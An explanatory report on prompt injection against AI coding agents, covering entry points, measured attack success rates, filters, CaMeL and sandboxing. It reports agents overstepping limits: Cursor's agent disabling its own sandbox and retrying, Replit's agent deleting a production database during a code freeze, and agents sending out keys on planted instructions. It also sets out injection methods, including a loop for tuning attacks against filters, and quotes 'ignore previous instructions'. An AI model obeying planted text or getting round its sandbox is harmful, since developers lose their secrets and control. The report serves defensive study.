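Maloyan and Namiot reviewed 78 studies and sorted attacks by how the text is delivered, what form it takes, and how far the effects spread. Deliveries can be direct, indirect, or through the protocols that connect agents to tools. The main protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models access to outside tools and data. Their scheme covers most of the places where outside text reaches a coding agent:

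| Entry point | How an outsider's text gets there | Place in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | A developer copies a project or a shared set of rules | Indirect, through the repository |
| Repository content | Comments or documentation come with someone else's code | Indirect, through the repository or documentation |
| Issues and error reports | Strangers can submit them | Issues are indirect, through the repository; error reports have no entry |
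| Web pages | The agent searches the web or opens a page | Indirect, through web content |
| Tool descriptions | A tool's maker writes the text that tells the model what it does | Protocol-level |
| Plugins | A developer installs a package of tools and instructions | No entry of their own, but tools that change after approval are protocol-level |

The paper's abstract gives 42 attack techniques, but its list of contributions gives 31, so the categories are more useful than the totals. Most of these entry points require very little of an attacker. The first four rows need only the lowest of the paper's three levels of attacker, who can only post content, such as an issue or a web page.

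Text in a repository can mislead a coding agent even when a developer is using the agent to check for security problems. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute hid instructions in an open-source library and had Claude Code and Codex review it for security problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. The instructions presented a script as part of the project's routine security checks, so running it seemed to be part of the review. The script then started a hidden program. Both agents were in modes that let them run commands they judge safe without asking for approval. The attack worked on several 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

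eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which setup steps in an ordinary-looking project led Claude Code to download and run outside code. Setup is an awkward case for any defence, because downloading and running other people's code is usually what it consists of.

GitHub issues are most dangerous when no one is monitoring the agent that reads them. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports a demonstration by the company Novee in which one untrusted issue could compromise automated workflows that used agents from all three companies.

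Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test web page that hid a command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button. Cursor's agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with a single keypress. The attack's success depended on the model, and it didn't work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October.

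Developers rarely read tool descriptions, but the harness includes them in the agent's context. Maloyan and Namiot recount a demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool's description contained an instruction for the agent to collect login credentials before using the tool.

A plugin can contain several components, commonly including skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yang and colleagues with 2,826 malicious skill files. The attacks succeeded 95.5–96.1% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% on Qwen Code. Red Hat (2026) points out that trust passes along a chain inside a plugin. A skill can invoke a command, which runs a script, which contacts another service, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

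### How often it worked in 2025

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured what happens when a developer imports an instruction file that an attacker has altered. They tested two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, in four steps:

1. They took five instruction files from a popular public collection and matched each with an open-source project.
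2. They wrote 314 attacks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. Each attack described a task for the terminal in neutral technical language and presented it as something to do before the main job. They inserted the attacks into the instruction files one at a time.
3. They asked the agent to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does) according to the file.
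4. They logged every command the agent ran and counted a success if one matched the purpose of the attack, even if it didn't fully work.

The editors could run commands without asking anyone. Liu and colleagues compared five combinations of editor and model on one of the projects:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, with automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
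| Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

When Cursor chose the model automatically, it followed between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks, depending on which of the five projects was tested. The harness seems to matter a great deal, since the same Claude model followed the attacks 17 percentage points less often in Copilot than in Cursor, and the gap for Gemini was more than 30 points. The experiment doesn't show which features of Copilot made the difference.

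Success also varied with the attacker's aim. Averaged over the five projects, Cursor carried out 91.1% of the attacks that surveyed the machine, 68.2% of those that looked for credentials, and 55.6% of those that sent data out. Maloyan and Namiot incorrectly describe data theft as the most successful category, at 84%. Sending data out had the lowest rate of the eleven categories.

Many of the attacks described only a goal, such as creating a new user account, and the agent worked out the command itself. One agent looking for cloud credentials searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the most likely folders and listed what it found. The planning ability that helps an agent handle a vague request also helps an attacker who doesn't know how the victim's machine is set up.

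Liu and colleagues also used 20 of the attacks to test which wording mattered. Changing the developer's request made little difference, and between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded with each version. The attacker's wording mattered much more. At least 15 of the 20 attacks worked when they stated that the task was compulsory, but at most one worked without that statement. The models therefore responded to text that looked like a project requirement rather than obeying every command, which makes sense because instruction files exist to state such requirements.

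In one of the paper's examples, an altered file contained instructions for Cursor to send the project's secret keys to an outside server, supposedly for debugging. Cursor displayed a message that it would find the keys and send them for debugging, then tried to do so. This explanation accurately described its next action but gave the attacker's cover story as the reason, and a developer who skimmed the message might have found it routine.

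These rates come from 2025 software tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers ran each test only once, used instruction files as the only entry point, and turned off confirmations. Their scoring was lenient, but it proved mostly accurate when two of them checked 339 results by hand. Of the attacks counted as successes, 89.6% had fully carried out the intended action. Confirmations might also have helped less than expected. When the file told the agent to write the commands into the project's own code, the agent did so in 88.2% of 314 tests, and such commands run whenever the developer starts the program.

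### Instruction files planted in 2026

Newer agents refuse some of the blunter attacks, but October 2026 results from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for coding agents, show that instruction files still work as a means of attack. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports the results.

Forever's software stopped an attack on a customer's computer that used an AGENTS.md file disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. The file was designed to make Codex install a malicious package. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's permission, and a coding agent that starts work there may treat the file as standing instructions. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in that folder.

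Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. When the researchers tested the file in a trusted folder, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task they gave it. In most tests, the package was a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command. The researchers say the file's length (13 kilobytes) and dull tone helped, because Codex refused a short request to install a package.

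The researchers wrote a different attack for Claude Code. Their CLAUDE.md file contained an instruction to make a small settings change, presented as normal company configuration, that would send Claude Code's requests to a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time. Each request carried the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code on the machine during the same session.

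The two percentages are for different attacks, one using a real attacker's file that installs software and the other using a researchers' file that redirects network traffic. Forever says that Claude was much harder to fool, which may well be true, but a fair comparison would test both agents with the same attacks. Help Net Security's report also doesn't give the number of attempts or the model versions.

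Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous to the design, because operating systems already ask for approval before running a downloaded program, and a toolmaker could require similar approval before an agent obeys a downloaded instruction file.

### Orders hidden in an error report

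A developer who never opens an untrusted project can still expose an agent to strangers' text, because some services accept reports from anyone. Sentry, for example, is a popular tool that collects errors from running software. A website has to send its errors from visitors' browsers, so the credential for submitting them is public, and a stranger can use it to submit a false error.

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells security for AI agents, showed that such an error can contain instructions. In the attack described in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026), a developer asks an agent to fix the unresolved errors, and the agent fetches them from Sentry through MCP. The false error looks the same as Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem, so the agent follows it and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

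Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It says it confirmed that more than 100 real targets were exploitable and found 2,388 organisations with credentials that an attacker could use. Many of those organisations may never point an agent at their error reports. Agents ran the code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. This is understandable, since an agent asked to fix errors has to pay attention to what the error reports contain.

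*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can lead a coding agent to use the developer's permissions to read sensitive data.

### Plugin4Shell needed no persuasion

Plugin4Shell is a flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The security company AIR published it on 17 September 2026 in a post titled *Plugin4Shell*. The attacks above all work by getting a model to act on an attacker's text, but this flaw doesn't involve the model's judgement, so a model that recognised every injection would still have been exposed.

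Marketplaces protect plugins by pinning them. A reviewer approves one version of the code, and the marketplace records that version's hash, a 40-character identifier. The agent should install only the code with that hash. All four agents requested the pinned version but never checked which version they received. Under some conditions, someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code.

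The attack needed no click from the victim because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moved a plugin to a newly reviewed version, the agent could fetch the attacker's code instead. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent would then report a clean installation of the approved version. The harness's record, which an investigator could usually rely on to learn what happened, would therefore be wrong.

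An attacker first needs control of a plugin that people use. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* says an attacker can either publish a useful plugin and corrupt it later or take over someone else's repository. AIR says a skill it built spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also says 925 skills in active use "were hijacked" from their maintainers, wording that could refer to its own research or to other people's attacks.

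The repair is small. After fetching the code, the agent compares its hash with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR told the companies about the flaw in June, and they responded very differently:

| Company | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179 |
| OpenAI | Fixed in Codex 0.146.0 |
| Microsoft | No fix for Copilot |
| Google | No fix for Gemini CLI, which it is retiring; advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity |

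The attack on Copilot depends on giving a branch in the repository a name that imitates a hash. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub disputes how exposed its users are and says its platform blocks such names. AIR replies that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts, some of which allow such names.

Both statements appear to be true. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects the names, so a Copilot user whose plugins all come from GitHub seems safe from this version of the attack. Other users depend on the policies of a host they may never have thought about. A check inside Copilot would protect all its users and takes about one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support. It also wouldn't protect Gemini CLI,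 where the flaw works differently.

AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and says its customers weren't affected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is debatable because in January Maloyan and Namiot had already catalogued tools that change their behaviour after approval.

### Attacks found in use

Plugin4Shell, RoguePilot and the tests by AI Now, Mozilla, Novee and Invariant Labs were demonstrations with no reported victims. Plugin4Shell's exploits worked against all four agents. Tenet's work was also research, but it involved real organisations' systems.

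The file that Forever found on a customer's computer was a real attack, and so was a campaign against GitHub projects in early 2026 that Pillar Security investigated. The attacker gave plain-language instructions to developers' own AI tools, which then did work that would once have required malicious software. The GitHub account behind the campaign, created on 20 February, described itself as an "autonomous security research agent" and claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5, but an attacker's description of itself is poor evidence. The campaign has ended and the affected projects have repaired the damage, but Pillar says thousands of other projects still have the same weaknesses in their automated workflows.

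Two cases can't show how common such attacks are, and companies that sell protection have an interest in publicising them. Attacks may also go unnoticed. The malicious package named in the AGENTS.md file belonged to a campaign that ran for about two years before anyone detected it, and nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer.

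## Which defences stop outside text from directing the agent?

Plugin4Shell was a flaw in the harness, so Anthropic and OpenAI could fix it with a small check there. No such check exists to stop an agent from obeying a hostile instruction it reads in a log. Toolmakers have tried training models to give outside text less authority and filtering what enters and leaves the model. Some researchers have redesigned the agent so that outside text never reaches the part that chooses actions.

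### Training the model to rank its instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". As Maloyan and Namiot summarise it, the hierarchy ranks the toolmaker's system instructions highest, the user's instructions next, and tool results and other outside content lowest. Training uses examples in which two texts conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. If the trained model reads the planted log line containing a request for the company's passwords, it should ignore the line and finish deleting the deployments.

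This training needs a steady supply of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to produce them. The attacker and defender train against each other, so the attacks should get harder as the defender improves. OpenAI used this method on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It also tried to preserve the model's ability to do legitimate tasks, because a model that resisted injections by ignoring all outside text would be useless.

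The result is a tendency in the model that nothing in the harness enforces. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that the hierarchy reduces attacks without eliminating them. They cite Anthropic's own figure of 88% of injections blocked for Claude 3.7, a 2025 model.

The ranking is also hard to apply in coding. An AGENTS.md file is part of the project, which suggests the lowest rank, but its purpose is to give agents standing instructions. A model that ranks it low may ignore the project's real conventions. Ranking it high gives that authority to anyone who can edit the file, which is roughly what happened with the planted instruction files in Forever Security's tests.

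### What the toolmakers' tests found

Toolmakers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the test reports released with new models. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether extra safeguards around the model are running, and what work the agent is doing. In the table below, the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI systems.

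| Model | Work | Tester | Safeguards | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained setting | Anthropic | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Anthropic | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Anthropic | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Anthropic | On | 200 | 57.1% |
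| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan | Not stated | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan | Not stated | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | Gray Swan | On | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's set of indirect attacks | OpenAI | Not stated | 1 | 0.21% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) gives only a comparison with Opus 5, in which the new model did about as well or better on every injection test the company reports. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Its product announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), makes the slightly stronger claim that the model is "more resistant than Opus 5".

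The 0% for Opus 4.6 is the table's only result for coding alone, but the attacks described earlier suggest that coding agents are still vulnerable. AI Now's planted instructions worked on Opus 4.8, a later model, and Forever's altered CLAUDE.md file often worked on Claude Code. Both attacks looked like a project's ordinary rules. A constrained test may contain little text of that kind, so the 0% probably reflects the attacks and setting tested more than coding in general.

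Comparisons between companies are also uncertain, even when they use the same outside tester. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was hijacked at least once in 15 attempts 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's chart and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's card. OpenAI's figures use 1,810 attacks selected from contests in early 2026, and Anthropic's may use a different selection or different settings. The gap between Opus 5 and Astra is proportionally much larger than the gap between the two Sol figures, so Opus 5 was probably harder to hijack, but saying it was four times harder would be too precise.

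OpenAI's internal result deserves more caution than Gray Swan's because the company trained Astra against an automated attacker and then measured it with tests from the same programme. Resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and to 99.99% on a related test in which users try to override the system's instructions. Some of the improvement could come from training on attacks similar to those in the tests.

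Gray Swan isn't entirely independent of the companies either. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public contest in indirect prompt injection, include staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as the British and American government institutes that test AI. This gives the work broad expertise, but the companies whose models compete also help write up the contest.

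Gray Swan now publishes a tracker that it says it funds itself. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against the worst, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team could lose most of its protection just by switching models to save money. A newer version of the same model can also be less resistant. The blogger cozypet, citing Anthropic's own card, writes that Opus 4.8 resisted injection less well than Opus 4.7 when neither had safeguards.

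### How a small failure rate adds up

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For ten attacks it is 9.6%, and it passes 50% at the 69th attack. The 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports the same rate from a test in which an attacker combined known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance of at least one success is about 18% for 100 attacks and 86% for 1,000.

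Here *n* is the number of attacks, not documents. If an agent reads 10,000 outside texts in a month and ten are hostile, *n* is ten. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the fraction of outside texts that are hostile in ordinary projects.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, which makes the formula too pessimistic for a single target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model at three numbers of attempts:

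| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

(The 63% in the last row is unrelated to the 63% above.) The prediction probably fails because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one situation out of ten and never succeed in the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each situation, attacks will have succeeded in only about 10% of them.

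Correlation between attempts is better for an individual developer than for a toolmaker. It doesn't change the average number of successes, since 100 attacks with a 1% success rate still produce one on average, but it makes the successes cluster. An attacker who finds wording that works on one developer's agent can post it where thousands of agents with the same model will read it, and it will probably work on many of them.

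### Filters, and attackers who practise against them

A filter is separate software that inspects text before the model reads it, or inspects the model's proposed action before the harness runs it. The simplest filters look for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Maloyan and Namiot cite work by Greshake and colleagues in which attackers evaded most filters by encoding the text or splitting its words. More elaborate filters use another model to judge whether text contains an attack.

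Every filter can miss an attack or raise a false alarm over harmless text. Because hostile text is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. For the agent above, with 9,990 harmless texts and ten hostile ones, a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text will raise about 110 alarms, about 100 of them false. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. The problem is probably worse in coding than in most other work, because honest setup guides are full of sentences like "run this script before you continue".

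An attacker can disguise a sentence more easily than an upload of the password file, so checking the agent's actions can catch some attacks that checking text misses. MELON, one such defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside text. But an injected action that looks like part of the job, such as installing a package during setup, is hard to recognise from the action alone.

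In a hard setting, where an attacker had 200 attempts at an Opus 4.6 agent operating a computer, safeguards reduced the attacker's chance of success from 78.6% to 57.1%. That reduction is useful, but the attacker is still more likely than not to succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a later test in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Anthropic ran that test on its own product, and it covered only browsing. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

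Many tests of filters use a fixed collection of attacks. A good score shows that the filter recognises those attacks, or others like them. An attacker who knows about the filter can do something else:

1. Set up a copy of the agent and the filter.
2. Write an injection and see whether the filter flags it and whether the agent obeys.
3. Change the wording, and keep any change that brings the attack closer to success.
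4. Repeat until both work, then post the text where real agents will read it.

Software can do the rewording through random search, which tries many small changes, or reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write attacks that get through. It can also use gradient descent, which uses a defender's internal calculations to find the changes that will help most. This requires access to those calculations or to a similar model.

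*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences in this way. Maloyan and Namiot list the results for six filters, with the share of attacks that got through before and after the attackers adapted:

| Filter | Originally reported | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | under 5% | 93% |
| PromptGuard | under 3% | 91% |
| PIGuard | under 5% | 89% |
| TaskTracker | under 8% | 85% |
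| Instruction detection | under 12% | 82% |
| Model Armor | under 10% | 78% |

The original scores were useless for predicting the later ones. PromptGuard had the best reported figure and the second-worst adaptive one.

This test gives attackers thousands of tries with immediate feedback. They don't usually get that on a developer's laptop, but coding agents are commercial products, so an attacker can subscribe to one and practise in private. The test may be too generous to attackers when a company builds its own filter and never publishes it, although the secrecy will last only until somebody works out how the filter behaves.

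Maloyan and Namiot go further in their abstract, claiming that most of the 18 defences they analysed stop less than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. Their evidence doesn't support "most". Their list of contributions gives 12 defences instead of 18, and the paper contains adaptive results for only the six filters above. Those six fit the claim, since they stopped between 7% and 22% of attacks, but six is not a majority of either 18 or 12. They also write that adaptive attacks beat all 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* more than 90% of the time, but their own table contradicts this for four of the six filters.

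Most of the other defences in the paper have been tested only against attackers who didn't adapt, or have results of unclear strength. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections, has reported error rates below 1%, but Maloyan and Namiot call its testing against adaptive attackers limited. A pipeline of several agents that check one another stopped all 55 types of attack in its test. SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction, cut the attack success rate from 96% to 2%. Any of these defences might hold up well, but it would be unwise to assume so after what happened to the six filters.

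The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks in the system cards were written for contests in early 2026, and later models face them as a fixed set. Allowing 15 attempts from that set is a tougher test than allowing one, but it doesn't measure how well a model would resist someone who makes 15 attempts and learns from each failure.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Even with training and filtering, a model with tools still reads hostile text. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which keeps hostile text away from the model that has tools. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's earlier idea of using one model to plan and another to read. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor, describes the parts, which might work as follows on a coding job.

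The developer types "delete preview deployments 212, 215 and 220 if nobody used them this week, then post a note on the public issue".

1. A planner model receives this request and a description of the tools, but no logs, files or web pages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
for n in [212, 215, 220]:
    log = read_log(n)
    unused = ask_reader(log, "Was this unused for the past week?", yes_or_no)
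    if unused:
        delete_deployment(n)
post_comment(issue, "Cleanup finished")
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches a log, it attaches labels to the text that record where it came from and who may read it. Here, only company staff may read the logs.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the log and answers the question. It has no tools. One log contains the outsider's order to upload the company's passwords. This model may be completely taken in, but it can only return a yes or a no, and no line of the program reads the passwords.
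4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with labels that show it came from the log.
5. Before each tool call, a policy receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the planner had decided to quote the log in the public comment, the policy could deny the call because the public isn't among the log's permitted readers.

The outsider can't add a step to the program, however persuasive the text is, because the planner never reads it. This is a much stronger property than a low attack success rate, because it holds whether the outsider tries 100 times or 100,000.

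The outsider can still influence the values. A forged log line might cause the quarantined model to identify deployment 215 as unused, and the program would then delete it. The damage is limited to the three deployments that the developer named. A policy could also block any deletion that depends on an outsider's text, but somebody has to write that policy. Strict policies will block legitimate work, and loosening them will let bad values through.

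The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks every value correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this is hard in Python, where types can change while a program runs, errors can send it down unexpected paths, and code can inspect and alter itself. The paper argues that these features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, even in CaMeL's restricted version of Python. Its assessment of CaMeL is otherwise favourable, partly because CaMeL works with models that a company can't retrain.

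Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for testing agents under attack. This probably means that CaMeL finished 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, so the other 22 or so would be unfinished tasks rather than successful attacks. Not all of these failures are due to CaMeL's design, since an agent without any defence also fails some tasks. AgentDojo's tasks are mostly office work such as email and bank payments, so the figure doesn't show how much programming CaMeL could do.

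FIDES, from Microsoft, also tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block injected actions. *CaMeLoT* keeps the same basic idea and adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to check a plan before it runs. In the deployment job, such a rule might require every deletion to come after a log check. Temporal logic can also require that something eventually happens (liveness), such as the note being added to the issue. Checking the order of steps seems useful for operations work, where a correct command at the wrong time can cause an outage.

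### Why programming resists this design

The deployment job suits CaMeL because the developer's request contains everything the planner needs, but many programming requests leave out necessary information. If the developer types "fix the bug in issue 41", the planner can't name the files to change or the tests to run until something has read the issue and the code. If the first fix fails, the error message determines what to try next. Most of an agent's value comes from adapting in this way, which means letting text from the project influence its actions.

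There are several ways around this, but each weakens the protection. The planner could read the issue directly, but a hostile issue could then rewrite the plan, which removes the guarantee. The harness could trust the project's own files while distrusting issues and web pages. That would protect against RoguePilot's hidden text but not against an altered instruction file, and the agent could still follow instructions in the project's documentation to download somebody else's code.

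A third option is to let the quarantined model write the fix and return it as a value, as it did with the yes-or-no answer. But unlike that answer, the fix is code, and the next line of the plan will run it as a test. The outsider's text then takes effect without choosing a tool. Cursor did something similar in Liu and colleagues' tests when it wrote an attacker's commands into the project's own code. CaMeL's labels would correctly record that the fix came from an untrusted issue, but a policy that blocks code with that label from running also prevents the agent from testing any fix that depends on the issue.

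The planner can also give the quarantined model a fixed list of options, which could be the project's 40 existing files and five approved commands, and let it choose among them. An attacker could still make the agent open the wrong file or run the tests twice, but couldn't add a command to the list. This would probably work well for routine jobs such as updating a library or renaming a function across a project. It would work badly for an unfamiliar bug, where nobody knows the options in advance.

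Maloyan and Namiot regard the trade-off between capability and security as fundamental, and it is hard to see how a planner could avoid it in this kind of work. They recommend Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that fixes issue 41 on a developer's laptop typically does all three, because it reads a stranger's report, can open the configuration file that contains the mail server's password, and can push code or contact a website.

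A team could follow the rule by splitting the job between two agents. The first reads the issue and writes a fix in a copy of the project that contains no secrets. The second has the credentials to release the login system and never reads the issue. The fix still passes from the first agent to the second, so a person or a further check has to determine whether the code is safe to run where the real passwords are.

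## Do approval requests and sandboxes limit the harm?

An agent that deletes login v1 locks customers out, whether it misread the developer's request or followed an instruction a stranger planted in a log. Safeguards outside the model, such as approval requests and sandboxes, can limit the damage in both cases because they act on the command regardless of why the model wrote it.

### Telling an agent not to, and making it impossible

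A developer can write "never delete anything in production" in CLAUDE.md. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to, and Replit's agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. The developer can instead run the agent under an account that has no right to delete production data. The database then rejects the agent's delete commands, however the model interpreted its instructions.

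In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe a near miss of this kind at the consultancy Thoughtworks. Their team was preparing a vibe-coded video tool for wider use when an AI tool proposed a role for a service account, an account used by software. The role would have let the account create access tokens and reach databases far beyond what the task required. The team noticed before running the code. Koul and colleagues still recommend loading security rules into the agent's context, which makes safe choices more likely, but they also want automatic checks to stop unsafe code and excessive permissions before release.

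Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 test in which a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, a defence that checks actions against the user's wishes would not have flagged it. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of reach.

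### Five layers

In the deployment job, the usual safeguards might look like this:

| Layer | What the team sets up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's account can delete preview deployments and nothing else | The agent deletes the wrong preview |
| Separate test and production systems | The agent works on a copy with invented users | Someone releases its faulty code |
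| Sandbox | Commands can write only to the project folder and can't use the network | The agent damages the project |
| Approval request | The developer sees each risky command before it runs | The developer approves a bad one |
| Backup and rollback | The team can restore what the agent deleted | Recent changes are lost, and leaked data stays leaked |

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. Amazon seems to have learned the value of least privilege from an outage. According to Tech Trenches' *The $6.3B Binance Hack Started With Familiar Mistakes*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took down a cost-tracking service in one region in December 2025. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and now requires peer review for production access.

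Permissions can be fine-grained. Users of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can let the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. For the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a way to let an agent save code to GitHub without holding the real credential. The agent has a limited substitute, and software outside the sandbox checks that the agent is writing to the permitted branch before attaching the real credential. But somebody has to know in advance what access a job needs, which is easy when the job is to delete three named deployments and much harder when it is to "fix the bug in issue 41".

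A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and commands an agent can reach. Anthropic documents several kinds for Claude Code, from a light one around each command to a separate virtual machine. Anthropic points out that a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the keys that log a developer into other machines, and one with unrestricted file access could escape by changing files outside the sandbox.

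The default settings are compromises. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Codex can write to the project folder but can't use the network. Compilers and build tools keep files all over the disk, so Codex can read most of it, possibly including configuration files that contain passwords. OpenAI acknowledges that harm is still possible within these limits. For example, an agent could add malicious code to a formatting tool installed in the project. The change might not appear in the list of modified files, and the developer's editor could run the code outside the sandbox the next time the developer saves a file.

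A sandbox can also work as designed and still let data out. Cowork's network filter had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers. In an outside researcher's demonstration, Claude read a malicious file containing an attacker's access key and upload instructions, then sent the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now rejects any key that doesn't belong to the session. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a comparable flaw in Docker Sandboxes, patched in November 2026, that could expose credentials even though the isolation held.

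A sandbox that the agent can turn off is hardly stronger than an instruction in CLAUDE.md. In Forever Security's demonstration, a web page contained a hidden command, which Cursor's sandbox blocked at first. Help Net Security reports that the agent then turned off the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

Isolating an agent makes it harder to find out what it did. Companies that tried Cowork asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and the answer was that the isolation confining the agent also blocks outside software from observing it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

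### How carefully people read approval requests

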